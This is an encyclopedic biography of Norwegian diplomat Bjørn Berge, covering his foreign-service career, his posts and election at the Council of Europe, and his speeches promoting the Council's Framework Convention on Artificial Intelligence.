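# Bjørn Berge: career of the Norwegian diplomat and former Deputy Secretary General of the Council of Europe

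## Education and Norwegian diplomatic career, 1984 to 2009

Bjørn Berge is a Norwegian diplomat who served as Deputy Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, from 1 March 2021 until Tanja Gonggrijp of the Netherlands succeeded him on 1 September 2026. He joined its staff in 2009 as director of the Secretary General's private office and became Secretary to the Committee of Ministers in 2017. His public work there came to include artificial intelligence. Before joining the Council, he worked for the Norwegian government for almost two decades, at embassies, in the foreign ministry and in the Prime Minister's Office. He was a speechwriter for a time, and all four of his published books are about speeches.

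Ten states, including Norway, founded the Council of Europe in May 1949. It now has 46 members, and its work centres on the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that lets individuals take a member state to the European Court of Human Rights. The organisation is separate from the European Union. Its members include every EU country and some countries outside the EU, such as Norway.

The Committee of Ministers makes the decisions and, according to the Council of Europe, sets policy and approves the budget. Its members are the member states' foreign ministers or their permanent representatives in Strasbourg. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has 306 members, drawn from national parliaments. It elects the Secretary General, who heads the staff and represents the organisation, and, in a separate vote, the Deputy Secretary General, who helps to manage the organisation and stands in when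 required. Both serve five-year terms. The Assembly chooses only among candidates whom the Committee of Ministers has put forward, so candidates for either post need support from governments before parliamentarians vote.

Most public information about Berge's early career comes from his later employer, the Council of Europe. Its 2026 *Curriculum Vitae* is the fullest account and agrees with a 2021 version on everything except one brief post. Its *Biography* adds some detail about his duties. Outside confirmation is only general. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Minister of Foreign Affairs congratulates Bjørn Berge* (2021), issued on his election as Deputy Secretary General, mentions his "wide-ranging experience" in the foreign service and the Prime Minister's Office but gives no dates or titles.

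### Education

Berge earned his first degree, a BA in international relations, at Concordia College in Moorhead, Minnesota, where he studied from 1984 to 1986 and graduated summa cum laude. He then studied at the Chengdu University of Science and Technology in China from 1986 to 1987, earning a certificate in Chinese language and culture.

From 1988 to 1990 he was back in the United States on a US government Fulbright scholarship, studying for an MA in international relations at the Paul Nitze School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), a Johns Hopkins University graduate school in Washington. Despite his year in Chengdu, his CV lists no posts in China, though he did serve in Malaysia.

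### From Kuala Lumpur to the OSCE

Berge entered the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in Oslo in 1990 through its training programme for new diplomats, and worked there as an adviser until 1992. His first foreign posting was to the Norwegian embassy in Kuala Lumpur, where he was Second Secretary, a junior diplomatic rank, from 1992 to 1995. The Council of Europe lists no particular portfolio for him there.

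In 1995 he moved to Vienna and was promoted to First Secretary in Norway's delegation to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE is an intergovernmental security body whose members include the United States, Canada and Russia as well as the countries of Europe and Central Asia. It had 55 participating states at the time. Each delegation is a standing mission whose diplomats attend meetings, negotiate on their government's instructions and report home.

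Berge continued to work on the same subject when he returned to Oslo in 1998 as Senior Adviser in the ministry's OSCE Chairmanship Unit. A different state chairs the OSCE each year, with its foreign minister as Chairman-in-Office, and Norway chaired it in 1999. The work began before 1999. The contents of the *OSCE Yearbook 1999*, from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, include a meeting of the OSCE's Ministerial Council in Oslo on 2 and 3 December 1998.

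The Kosovo crisis then dominated Norway's chairmanship. The OSCE had a large verification mission in the province, and on 1 March 1999 the OSCE (1999) announced that the Norwegian foreign minister, Knut Vollebæk, would travel to Pristina the next day to meet Serb and Albanian leaders and the heads of the mission. In his preface to the yearbook, Vollebæk (2000) called 1999 "the most challenging year in the history of the OSCE so far". He conceded that the OSCE and the other organisations involved had failed to contain the crisis, but mostly blamed the leadership in Belgrade.

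The Council of Europe gives Berge's title in the unit but does not describe his tasks, so his own work that year is harder to establish. He stayed until 2000 and so served through the whole chairmanship. The two OSCE posts together lasted about five years, the longest he spent on any one subject before he went to Strasbourg. They were also his first work inside a European intergovernmental organisation, where a proposal needs the agreement of dozens of governments.

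### The Foreign Minister, the Prime Minister and Stockholm

From 2000 to 2002 Berge was Deputy Director and Speechwriter in the Secretariat of the Foreign Minister, the small staff that works directly for the minister. The Council of Europe's biography of him calls this office the minister's "Cabinet", meaning a private office. According to the biography, he was also responsible there for all matters related to the Storting, the Norwegian parliament.

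He then spent two years (2002–04) in the Prime Minister's Office as Senior Adviser in its Department for International Affairs. The biography gives the title of the same job as "International Adviser to the Prime Minister", and PACE's *Bjørn Berge elected Deputy Secretary General of the Council of Europe*, the Assembly's notice of his 2021 election, describes it as senior adviser to the Prime Minister on international issues.

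In 2004 he went abroad again, to the embassy in Stockholm, where he headed the media and culture section until 2008 as Minister Counsellor, one of the most senior ranks below ambassador. Such sections deal more with the host country's journalists and cultural institutions than with its foreign ministry, so the post moved him into public diplomacy after several years of working on ministers' speeches and international briefs. Sweden made him a Commander of the Royal Order of the Polar Star in 2008.

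### Speechwriting and books

The Council of Europe says Berge wrote for three Norwegian foreign ministers, although only his 2000–02 post has "speechwriter" in its title. It does not name the ministers, so it is unclear whether they include Thorbjørn Jagland, the Labour politician and former prime minister who was foreign minister from 2000 to 2001. Berge worked in the minister's secretariat during Jagland's term, and some years later he ran Jagland's campaign.

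Berge's books, listed here under the English titles on his CV, all appeared after he had moved to Strasbourg. Cappelen Damm, an Oslo publishing house, published *The Power of Speeches* in 2013. His CV also gives the date 2016 for this book, presumably for a new edition. The same house published *The Prime Minister's New Year Speeches over the Last 70 Years* in 2016 and the two volumes of *The King's Speeches 1933–2020* in 2019 and 2020. The two volumes span three reigns, from Haakon VII to Harald V.

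His fourth book, *Words of Defiance*, turned from Norway to Ukraine. Biteback Publishing released it in London in spring 2026. It presents the wartime speeches of Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's foreign minister from March 2020 to September 2024. Kuleba had spent much of the war travelling to win political, military and economic support for his country in Europe, at the United Nations in New York, and in capitals such as Rabat, Lusaka, Beijing and New Delhi.

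Booksellers and institutions credit *Words of Defiance* differently. The German bookseller Schweitzer Online lists Berge as editor of the 352-page hardback, a British bookseller lists Kuleba as the author, and the Council of Europe lists the book as Berge's own. The contents explain the confusion, since the book combines the speeches with an account of how the war unfolded in international politics, including why the Kremlin chose to invade and which earlier mistakes had harmed Ukraine, and Berge also had access to Kuleba. Queen Mary University of London announced in *CEREES & MEI* a panel on the book for 24 April 2026 with Kuleba, Berge, Olesya Khromeychuk of the Ukrainian Institute London and the international lawyer Philippe Sands.

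Library catalogues can be misleading because another Norwegian author named Bjørn Berge wrote *In the Age of the Bombers*, a history of aerial bombing told through thirty aircraft. The diplomat's CV lists his three Norwegian titles under the fuller name Bjorn Magnus Berge, and Biteback Publishing's author page, *Bjorn Berge*, identifies the Berge who wrote the Kuleba book as the Council of Europe's deputy secretary general.

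### The campaign of 2008–09

Berge returned from Stockholm in 2008 and briefly served as Senior Adviser at the ministry. This is the only post that differs between the two versions of his CV. The Council of Europe's 2021 *Curriculum Vitae* includes it, and the 2026 version does not. He then received the rank of ambassador and stayed in Oslo to head the election campaign of Norway's candidate for Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Governments give this rank to diplomats on special missions as well as to heads of embassies, and it helps those who have to seek support from foreign ministers and other ambassadors.

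Neither CV names the candidate, but the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2009)4 on the appointment of the Secretary General* (2009) names Norway's nominee as Thorbjørn Jagland. Belgium, Hungary and Poland had also nominated candidates. The Committee of Ministers interviewed all four, consulted representatives of the Assembly, and on 12 May 2009 narrowed the list to Jagland and Włodzimierz Cimoszewicz of Poland, whose names went to the Assembly.

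By then Jagland was President of the Storting, and both the Norwegian government and the opposition supported him. According to NewsinEnglish.no, he argued that the Council of Europe would benefit from a leader from outside the European Union, although he had long wanted Norway to join the EU. He also rejected the common complaint that the EU overshadows the Council, saying the Council had all the instruments it needed to champion human rights.

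The Assembly was due to vote in June, but some members wanted a wider choice of candidates and the election was postponed to September, giving both campaigns another three months. The effort to widen the field failed, leaving the Pole and the Norwegian as the only candidates.

On 29 September 2009 the Assembly elected Jagland in the first round by 165 votes to 80, as Agence Europe reported in *Council of Europe* (2009). Berge's part in the victory is known only from his title as head of the campaign. The press wrote about the candidates, not their staff, and there is no published account of how he ran it. Jagland took office on 1 October, a month later than the Committee of Ministers had planned, and Berge moved to Strasbourg before the end of the year to direct Jagland's private office.

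## Posts at the Council of Europe, election and duties as deputy, 2009 to 2026

Berge spent almost seventeen years at the Council of Europe, first in two senior staff posts and then as its elected Deputy Secretary General. Nearly all the dates and duties in this section come from the Council's own notices and papers, although the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs also mentioned both staff posts when it congratulated him in 2021.

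### Director of the Private Office, 2009–17

From 2009 to 2017 Berge was Director of the Private Office, which works for both the Secretary General and the Deputy Secretary General. Thorbjørn Jagland, whose election campaign Berge had run, was Secretary General throughout. Gabriella Battaini-Dragoni of Italy, whom Berge later replaced, became deputy in 2012, according to *January 2021 part-session highlights* (2021), a summary by ALDE-PACE, the liberal group in the Assembly.

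The Council of Europe gives little detail of what Berge did in this job. Marja Ruotanen-Bourdages, a Finnish official, held it from September 2005 to August 2009 under Jagland's predecessor, Terry Davis. According to her CV, attached to the Council of Europe's *Deputy Secretary General* (2026), a paper on her later candidature for deputy, she handled relations with the Committee of Ministers and national governments, co-ordinated the Secretary General's agenda and communication, dealt with official visits and senior recruitment, and was secretary to the Senior Management Group. Berge's duties may have differed somewhat, since a new Secretary General can organise the office in his own way, but any director in the job sees most of what reaches the Secretary General.

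According to the Council of Europe, Berge helped to "prepare, co-ordinate and implement a number of comprehensive reforms" during these years. The Council does not name the reforms, so it is hard to credit him with any particular one. Ruotanen-Bourdages lists developing and following up reforms among her tasks as director, which suggests that such work was part of the job.

From 2013 to 2016 he also sat on the jury of the Nansen Refugee Award, which the UN refugee agency gives for work on behalf of refugees. From 2016 to 2020 he was on the jury of the Council of Europe's Raoul Wallenberg Prize, for humanitarian work.

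### Secretary to the Committee of Ministers, 2017–21

In 2017 Berge became Director General and Secretary to the Committee of Ministers. The foreign ministers who make up the committee rarely meet. Between their sessions, the Ministers' Deputies, mostly their ambassadors in Strasbourg, take decisions for them. The secretariat prepares the meetings, writes the background notes and keeps the record.

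There is a lot to prepare, because the Deputies meet about thirty times a year. Their numbered meetings went from 1379 in June 2020 to 1546 in December 2025. The Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers’ Deputies on 10 December 2025* (2025) illustrates the range of subjects, although it dates from after Berge's time as secretary. That day the ambassadors discussed migration, took note of Russia's withdrawal from the European convention against torture, and adopted guidelines on reintegrating women with links to terrorism and children affected by it. They also approved a recommendation on teaching people about social rights.

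While Berge was secretary, the Committee and the Assembly worked on a "complementary joint procedure" for cases in which a member state seriously violates its obligations under the organisation's Statute. The Assembly adopted a resolution on the procedure in January 2020, and ALDE-PACE welcomed its establishment a year later. Berge's secretariat worked for one of the two bodies involved, but his own contribution is unclear, and the Council of Europe's account of his career does not mention the procedure.

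In 2017 Berge moved from the private office, which serves the Secretary General, to become Secretary to the Committee, who serves the governments. By 2020 he had worked for both, and the ambassadors who would have to consider his candidature already knew him.

### The election of 2021

Under Article 36 of the Statute, the organisation's founding treaty, the Assembly elects the Deputy Secretary General from candidates put forward by the Committee of Ministers. The same article, reproduced in the Council of Europe's *Chapter VI*, forbids staff to hold a salaried government post and requires them to declare that their duty is to the Council of Europe. A government may sponsor a candidate, but the person elected does not work for that government.

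Norway sponsored Berge and Turkey sponsored Leyla Kayacik. In June 2020 the Ministers' Deputies submitted both names to the Assembly, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers’ Deputies on 23, 24 and 26 June 2020* (2020). Berge was still running the secretariat of the committee that drew up the list.

The Assembly was due to vote at its next session, but the Covid-19 pandemic delayed the election by several months. It had already cancelled its April session and then cancelled the June one. In October, an enlarged meeting of the Standing Committee, which acts for the Assembly between sessions, replaced the full session.

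The deputy's post had to be filled in the meantime. Liddell-Grainger (2021) reported in *Activities of the Assembly’s Bureau and Standing Committee* that the Secretary General had asked for an "exceptional prolongation" of Battaini-Dragoni's mandate, until the end of the month after the one in which the Assembly elected her successor. The Bureau, the Assembly's steering body, supported the request on 25 June 2020. On 19 November it interviewed Berge and Kayacik in private by videoconference.

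Members usually elect senior officials by secret ballot in Strasbourg. Schwabe (2020), in *Modification of the Assembly's Rules of Procedure on alternative arrangements*, proposed letting them vote electronically or by post when exceptional circumstances prevented this. His committee argued that the Assembly could no longer defer elections that the Statute and the organisation's conventions required it to hold. To vote electronically, members would give the secretariat a personal email address and a mobile phone number, and no delegation could have more voters than seats. On 9 December the Bureau chose electronic voting for the January session, which members attended in person or remotely.

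On 26 January 2021 the Assembly elected Berge over one other candidate by 185 votes to 112. Remote voting may have helped turnout, since only 194 members voted for a candidate when the Assembly chose his successor in 2026. The Assembly was also slightly larger in 2021 because Russia was still a member. The vote was secret, so the totals do not show which delegations or political groups supported him. Norway's foreign minister, Ine Eriksen Søreide, whose government had nominated him, called him "extremely well qualified".

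Under the rule for extending Battaini-Dragoni's mandate, the January election kept her in office until the end of February, which fits Berge's start on 1 March 2021. The Council of Europe's *New Deputy Secretary General* (2021) gives his term as five years from that date.

### Duties as deputy

Marija Pejčinović Burić of Croatia was Secretary General when Berge took office. Alain Berset, a former president of Switzerland, succeeded her on 18 September 2024. Agence Europe's *Former Swiss President Alain Berset elected Secretary General of Council of Europe* reported that he needed two rounds to defeat Indrek Saar of Estonia and Didier Reynders of Belgium. Berge's term was unaffected, and a Council of Europe (2024) organisation chart dated 18 September lists him as Berset's deputy.

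The official description of Berge's duties lists the Programme and Budget, staff policy, the Secretary General's reform agenda and unspecified "other key areas". It does not mention artificial intelligence. He gave speeches on AI as part of representing the whole organisation and had no separate AI portfolio.

The **Programme and Budget** sets out what the organisation will do and how much money each activity gets. The Committee of Ministers has the final say, so a deputy exerts influence by shaping the proposal before the governments decide. The sums are large for an organisation of this size. One of its main departments, the Directorate General of Democracy and Human Dignity, had about 600 staff in 2026 and managed more than €120 million.

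That figure includes money from outside the ordinary budget, and governments also make voluntary contributions. Berge took part in the formalities when Portugal's ambassador signed one such contribution on 9 March 2026 and Luxembourg's signed four on 20 March, according to his agenda, which the Council of Europe published.

Berge oversaw the policy on staff appointments, which in an international secretariat covers matters such as recruitment, contracts and conditions of service. Under the Statute, the Secretary General appoints all staff below the two elected heads. The staff come from many countries, with 38 nationalities among the 600 people in the democracy department, and some are temporary or on secondment. Berge's published agenda for the first half of 2026 has no entry on staffing, so there is no documented example from those months of how he used this authority.

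Berge advised the Secretary General on reforms and oversaw their implementation, in line with the Committee of Ministers' decisions. This meant explaining the secretariat's plans to governments and parliamentarians. The Council of Europe's *Dialogue with the Secretary General and the Deputy Secretary General* (2026) records one such discussion in February 2026, at which the Ministers' Deputies took note of a joint communication from Berset and Berge, but it does not describe the communication's contents.

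He had a similar role before the Reykjavik summit of the member states' heads of state and government in May 2023. On 3 March he and a senior official from the Icelandic foreign ministry discussed the preparations with the Assembly's Standing Committee in The Hague. According to ALDE-PACE's *#RoadToReykjavik*, the liberal group used the meeting to press for a joint session in Reykjavik between Assembly representatives and the national delegations.

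Standing in for the Secretary General is the hardest duty to document, because official records seldom show whether Berge was replacing someone or attending in his own right. PACE, for example, records that its Bureau held an exchange of views with him on 5 September 2025, but does not give the subject or state whether he was there in Berset's place.

Berge's agenda lists sixteen engagements between 28 January and 25 June 2026, many of them ceremonial. On 9 March, directly after the Portuguese signing, Ukraine's ambassador signed the organisation's convention protecting the legal profession. On 12 March Berge had four appointments: a conference of ombudspersons and national human rights institutions, a meeting with Reporters Without Borders, the close of a seminar on youth councils, and a meeting with senior Dutch officials. In May he attended the foreign ministers' annual session in Chișinău,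 and the following week he was back in Strasbourg for the inauguration of a tram in the colours of Monaco's presidency of the Committee of Ministers. The agenda shows only part of the job, since most work on budgets and staff happens in internal meetings.

From 2021 to 2026 Berge also sat on the Foundation Board of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in Montreal. Governments and the sports movement share the board's seats. His Council of Europe CV does not show whom he represented, but the dates match his term as deputy. The CV also lists the Order of the Golden Fleece, a Georgian decoration he received in 2021.

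### The end of his term and the 2026 succession

Berge's original five-year term ran to the end of February 2026. The Ministers' Deputies opened the procedure to choose his successor only on 10 December 2025 and gave governments until 12 March 2026, after that term had expired, to nominate candidates.

He stayed in office for another six months. His agenda continues into late June, and on 23 June the Council of Europe (2026) still described him as the "outgoing" deputy. It is unclear on what basis he stayed, because the organisation's papers on the succession do not mention a decision to extend his mandate. In 2020, by contrast, there was a formal request to keep Battaini-Dragoni in place.

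Finland, Romania, Spain and France each nominated a candidate, and the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg jointly nominated a fifth. According to a resolution published by the Council of Europe (2026), the Committee of Ministers' Deputies interviewed all five on 25 March, consulted representatives of the Assembly on 20 April and submitted two names to the Assembly on 29 April. These were Tanja Gonggrijp, the Benelux candidate, and Marja Ruotanen-Bourdages, the Finnish official who had once directed the private office. The Assembly's Bureau interviewed both in private on 21 May, according to PACE (2026).

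The choice was between Gonggrijp, a national diplomat, and Ruotanen-Bourdages, a member of the organisation's staff. Gonggrijp had joined the Dutch foreign ministry in 2002, had been ambassador to Sri Lanka and the Maldives, and had represented the Netherlands at the Council of Europe since 2022. Ruotanen-Bourdages had worked for the organisation for more than 35 years and headed its democracy department. By 2021, Berge had worked both as a national diplomat and on the organisation's staff.

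The Assembly voted on 23 June 2026. Of the 198 members who took part, four left their ballots blank, so a candidate needed 98 votes to win (Council of Europe, 2026). Gonggrijp received 135 and Ruotanen-Bourdages 59. Gonggrijp's five-year term began on 1 September.

There is no public record of Berge taking a new post since then. His CV ends with his post as Deputy Secretary General and his WADA seat, but it appears to date from before he left Strasbourg.

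## How artificial intelligence became part of his public role, 2019 to 2026

Artificial intelligence was not in Berge's official portfolio, but between 2022 and 2025 he spoke about it in Rome, Kyoto, Strasbourg, Lillestrøm, Seoul and London. In most of these speeches he promoted the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI, a treaty meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments had begun work on the idea of such a treaty before he became Deputy Secretary General.

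### From Helsinki to the CAI

At their 2019 session in Helsinki, the member states' ministers "gave the green light" to look into standards for AI, as Berge recalled in his 2022 speech *High Level Segment*. The Committee of Ministers then set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to study whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. Berge was Secretary of the Committee of Ministers at the time, but there is no record of him shaping the outcome.

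The website of the Deputy Secretary General's office carries the speech that opened CAHAI's first meeting later that year, but doesn't name the speaker. The speech is not Berge's, since he became deputy only in 2021; Gabriella Battaini-Dragoni held the post in 2019. According to the Council of Europe's *Opening of the 1st meeting of the Ad Hoc Committee*, the speaker counted nearly two hundred ethical charters on AI worldwide, up from four or five in 2006, and objected that they were all self-regulation. The speaker also argued that common legal rules could help innovation by giving companies certainty and the public more reason to trust the technology. It remained open whether those rules should be a framework convention and how compliance would be checked.

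CAHAI produced a feasibility study and then outlined what a binding instrument might include. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) succeeded CAHAI in 2022, with a mandate to negotiate the text.

### Two speeches in Rome

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) first met in Rome on 4 April 2022, during Italy's presidency of the Committee of Ministers. Berge had been Deputy Secretary General for thirteen months and spoke twice that day.

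He told an audience of officials and invited guests about the Council of Europe's existing treaties and guidance, including its data protection convention, a recommendation on the human rights impacts of algorithms and an ethical charter on AI in the courts. He then said he hoped for "a new framework convention" that could serve as a platform for co-operation, like the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. A framework convention sets general principles and leaves most of the detail to national law. The Budapest Convention was an attractive model because it was open to states outside Europe and many had joined.

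His speech to the committee was more cautious. Berge said in *Opening of the First Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* that the aim was "to regulate as much as necessary, not as much as possible". He believed member states wanted an instrument that would not stifle innovation. But he said that national initiatives, ethical standards and non-binding guidance were "simply not enough" in a competitive market that crossed borders. A binding but general treaty could meet both concerns, and the committee eventually produced one.

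Berge asked the committee to avoid overlap with other organisations and mentioned UNESCO, the OECD and the European Union. He cited an EU white paper, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. He did not mention the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed a year earlier and which was the EU measure most likely to overlap with the CAI's work.

Governments had not yet agreed to a convention. Berge told the committee that ministers would decide the final aim of the work in Turin on 20 May. He was firmer about the autumn 2023 deadline, which the negotiators missed by several months.

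### Kyoto, 2023

On 8 October 2023 Berge gave the opening remarks at a session on AI and human rights at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. The forum is an annual United Nations meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners from around the world discuss internet policy but do not negotiate treaties.

The CAI had published a working draft that summer and now hoped to finish by May 2024. In *Internet Governance Forum*, Berge made "a specific appeal" to the governments in the room to consider joining the negotiations and later signing the treaty. He said that Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay had joined that week. The United States, Canada, Mexico, Israel and Japan were already taking part.

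The appeal probably did not bring in many more states. Eleven non-member states negotiated the treaty in the end, and Berge had already named nine of them in Kyoto. The other two were Australia and the Holy See.

He also argued that some of the necessary law already existed, citing a European Court of Human Rights judgment that online news portals can be liable if they fail to promptly remove clearly unlawful user comments. The new treaty would add principles written for AI, and a non-binding method for assessing the risks of AI systems would follow it.

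### What the Framework Convention covers

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024. The Council of Europe, which calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Its principles, which include human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency, accountability and reliability, apply from the design of an AI system through to its use.

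States that join must assess the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, repeat the assessments over time and act on the results. People affected by an AI system must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to challenge a decision that relies on the system. They should also be told when they are dealing with a machine. Authorities must be able to ban or suspend certain uses.

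The convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, each party can either apply the convention's provisions or take other measures to the same end. Norway, which signed on the first day, chose to apply the provisions, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would meet its obligations mainly through the AI Act.

The treaty has wide exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Research and development is also exempt unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

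### Signatures and ratifications

Signing the convention only expresses an intention to join. According to the Council of Europe, the convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it.

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Even if four more signatories had ratified the treaty the next day, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027, so it is not in force in December 2026.

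Fifteen of the 21 signatories are member states of the Council of Europe. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed in its own name. The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Unless more governments sign, those three will have to come from the 15 member states that have signed, which include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, as well as very small states such as Andorra and San Marino.

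### Riyadh, 2024

After the treaty opened for signature in Vilnius, the Council of Europe's leaders had to find more signatories and persuade them to ratify it. Berge was due to introduce a session on the treaty at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Riyadh on 15 December 2024. The IGF (2024) described his part as a general presentation of the treaty and its global significance.

Berge does not seem to have spoken at the session. In Digital Watch's transcript, *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024), the CAI's chair, Ambassador Thomas Schneider of Switzerland, opens the session and turns immediately to the Australian ambassador. Berge is not among the speakers, and no other source confirms that he spoke.

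The people who did speak had negotiated the text for their governments, and Berge had no visible part in the work they described. David Fairchild of Canada said that most of the negotiating states had no AI legislation of their own, so the negotiators had to create a minimum standard from nothing. He thought the result could have been stronger or weaker. Mauricio Gibson of the United Kingdom recalled that his delegation had brought a group together at "the 11th hour" to find common ground on how the convention would apply.

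### Parliamentarians, signings and the forum in Norway

Berge's next known speech on AI was on 9 April 2025, when he gave the keynote at an event on AI governance held alongside the Parliamentary Assembly's spring session in Strasbourg. He told parliamentarians that technology "is not good or bad" in itself and that what people do with it matters, according to the Council of Europe's *Parliamentarians can promote responsible AI governance* (2025). That report's headline called for the convention to enter into force quickly. Parliamentarians were a sensible audience for this message because in many countries parliament must approve a treaty before the government can ratify it.

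Ukraine became the 16th signatory of the AI convention on 15 May 2025, during EuroDIG, a European conference on internet governance, in Strasbourg. The Council of Europe's notice (2025) named only the Ukrainian deputy minister, Oleksandr Borniakov. The Odessa Journal's *Ukraine has signed an international convention on AI to guarantee safety* (2025), citing Ukraine's digital ministry, reported that Berge signed "on behalf of the Council of Europe". The organisation is not a signatory, so he was presumably signing the accompanying paperwork.

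On 23 June he was in Lillestrøm, near Oslo, where Norway was hosting that year's Internet Governance Forum. The Council of Europe (2025) had announced that he would take part in a high-level session on Big Tech and the "information space" and a shorter event on equality in AI. He and David Reichel of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency helped to introduce the discussion at the equality event. According to the Council of Europe's *Participants from 170 countries meet in Norway*, Berge said that AI affected people's access to jobs, services, information and justice, and that it too often reinforced inequality. He presented the Framework Convention and the EU's AI Act together as a legal basis for protecting people's rights.

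Uruguay's ambassador to France, Enrique Loedel Soca, signed the convention in Strasbourg on 2 September 2025 in Berge's presence. The Council of Europe (2025) noted that Uruguay was the first Latin American country to sign. The country had joined the negotiations almost two years earlier, the same week as Berge's Kyoto speech.

### HUDERIA and the Seoul summit

On 2 December 2025 Berge opened a plenary session at the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul. Three technical standards bodies organised the summit: the International Electrotechnical Commission, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Telecommunication Union. The Council of Europe put attendance at 300 senior leaders. The other panellists included officials from the United Nations, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization.

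Berge spent much of his time promoting HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing what an AI system could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention obliges states to make such assessments but describes them only in general terms. HUDERIA offers public authorities and companies non-binding guidance on carrying them out.

In *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*, Berge distinguished the HUDERIA Methodology of 2024, which sets out the general approach, from the HUDERIA Model of 2025, which gives more concrete guidance on assessing risks and overseeing AI systems. A year earlier in Riyadh, Schneider had explained that the CAI had just adopted a guidance document of about twenty pages and would next write a far more detailed one with questionnaires. Its members were working with standards bodies so that programmers would recognise the approach. The Council of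 Europe also runs training through its HUDERIA Academies, including for partners in Africa, Asia and the Americas.

In Seoul, Berge proposed that the convention supply the legal principles and the standards bodies write the operational detail, including the metrics and benchmarks for which they had the expertise. He said the Council of Europe did not want to duplicate their work.

He also urged every state to sign and ratify the convention, which he described as "now in the process of ratification". No government had ratified it at that point, though governments may have been preparing to. The EU became the first party more than five months later.

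### London

On 15 December 2025 Berge opened a two-day parliamentary conference on AI at the UK Parliament with Sir Lindsay Hoyle, the Speaker of the House of Commons. The Parliamentary Assembly had organised it with the British parliament, and the Council of Europe said one of its purposes was to build support for the convention.

In *Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence organised by PACE*, Berge (2025) spoke mainly about the threat to democracy. He warned that AI had changed how citizens form opinions and had made it easier for foreign states to manipulate information and undermine elections. He cited deepfake videos of Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, as he had in Seoul. He wanted automated systems to assist people, including elected representatives, without replacing them. The other dangers he listed included AI-designed viruses and AI's electricity consumption.

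He said seventeen countries and the EU had signed the convention, which matches the treaty table for that date. He counted four non-member states among them, but the table lists five.

In Rome in 2022, Berge had called AI "an emerging technology" and spent part of his speech reassuring people who feared too much regulation. By late 2025 he was giving much more time to disinformation and deepfakes, and he presented the convention as a large part of the answer. The convention's text only modestly supports that claim about disinformation. Asked about this in Riyadh, Schneider said that the treaty contained one very general reference to protecting democratic processes and did not go much further, because countries organise those processes so differently. A state that ratifies it would still have to decide for itself what to do about a deepfake of a candidate.

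The texts from Seoul and London are prepared versions, marked "check against delivery", so what he said may have differed. The Council of Europe does not say who drafted them. Berge had been a speechwriter, but it would be a guess to say he wrote them himself.

### How the work was shared

The Secretary General was the treaty's main public representative. Marija Pejčinović Burić gave the speech at the opening in Vilnius, where the first ten signatories signed, less than two weeks before Alain Berset succeeded her. Berset later attended the signing by Montenegro's foreign minister, according to *Montenegro signs Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on his website. He also spoke about the convention at the opening of EuroDIG, according to Digital Watch's *Opening* (2025), three days before Berge took part in Ukraine's signing at the same conference.

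Berset's role is even clearer in 2026. In January he spoke on AI governance in Davos (*Digitalswitzerland WEF 2026 lunch event*, 2026), and he met Armenia's foreign minister around the time the minister signed the convention, according to Report's *Armenia signs CoE's AI convention* (2026). North Macedonia's justice minister signed in Skopje on 8 May, during an official visit by Berset. MIA's *North Macedonia signs CoE Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the two men as signing together, much as the Ukrainian ministry had described Berge's part a year earlier.

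A week later the EU ratified the convention at the foreign ministers' session in Chișinău. Berge attended the session, but the Council of Europe (2026) mentioned only the Secretary General as present at the ratification. Albania signed the convention on 15 June, the day its justice minister signed three conventions at a meeting with Berset in Strasbourg (Albanian government, 2026).

Protocol probably explains much of this pattern. Berset attended when the foreign and justice ministers signed, while Berge attended for Ukraine's deputy minister and Uruguay's ambassador. Berge also attended signings of other treaties by ambassadors, such as Albania's signing of the Council of Europe's Landscape Convention on 11 February 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). His attendance at two AI signings is therefore weak evidence of a special role in AI policy.

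His last known engagement on AI was in London. There is no record of him giving a speech on AI or signing anything related to it in 2026, although he remained deputy until the end of August. He had been out of office for a week when the Council of Europe marked the convention's second anniversary with a conference in Zurich on 7 September.
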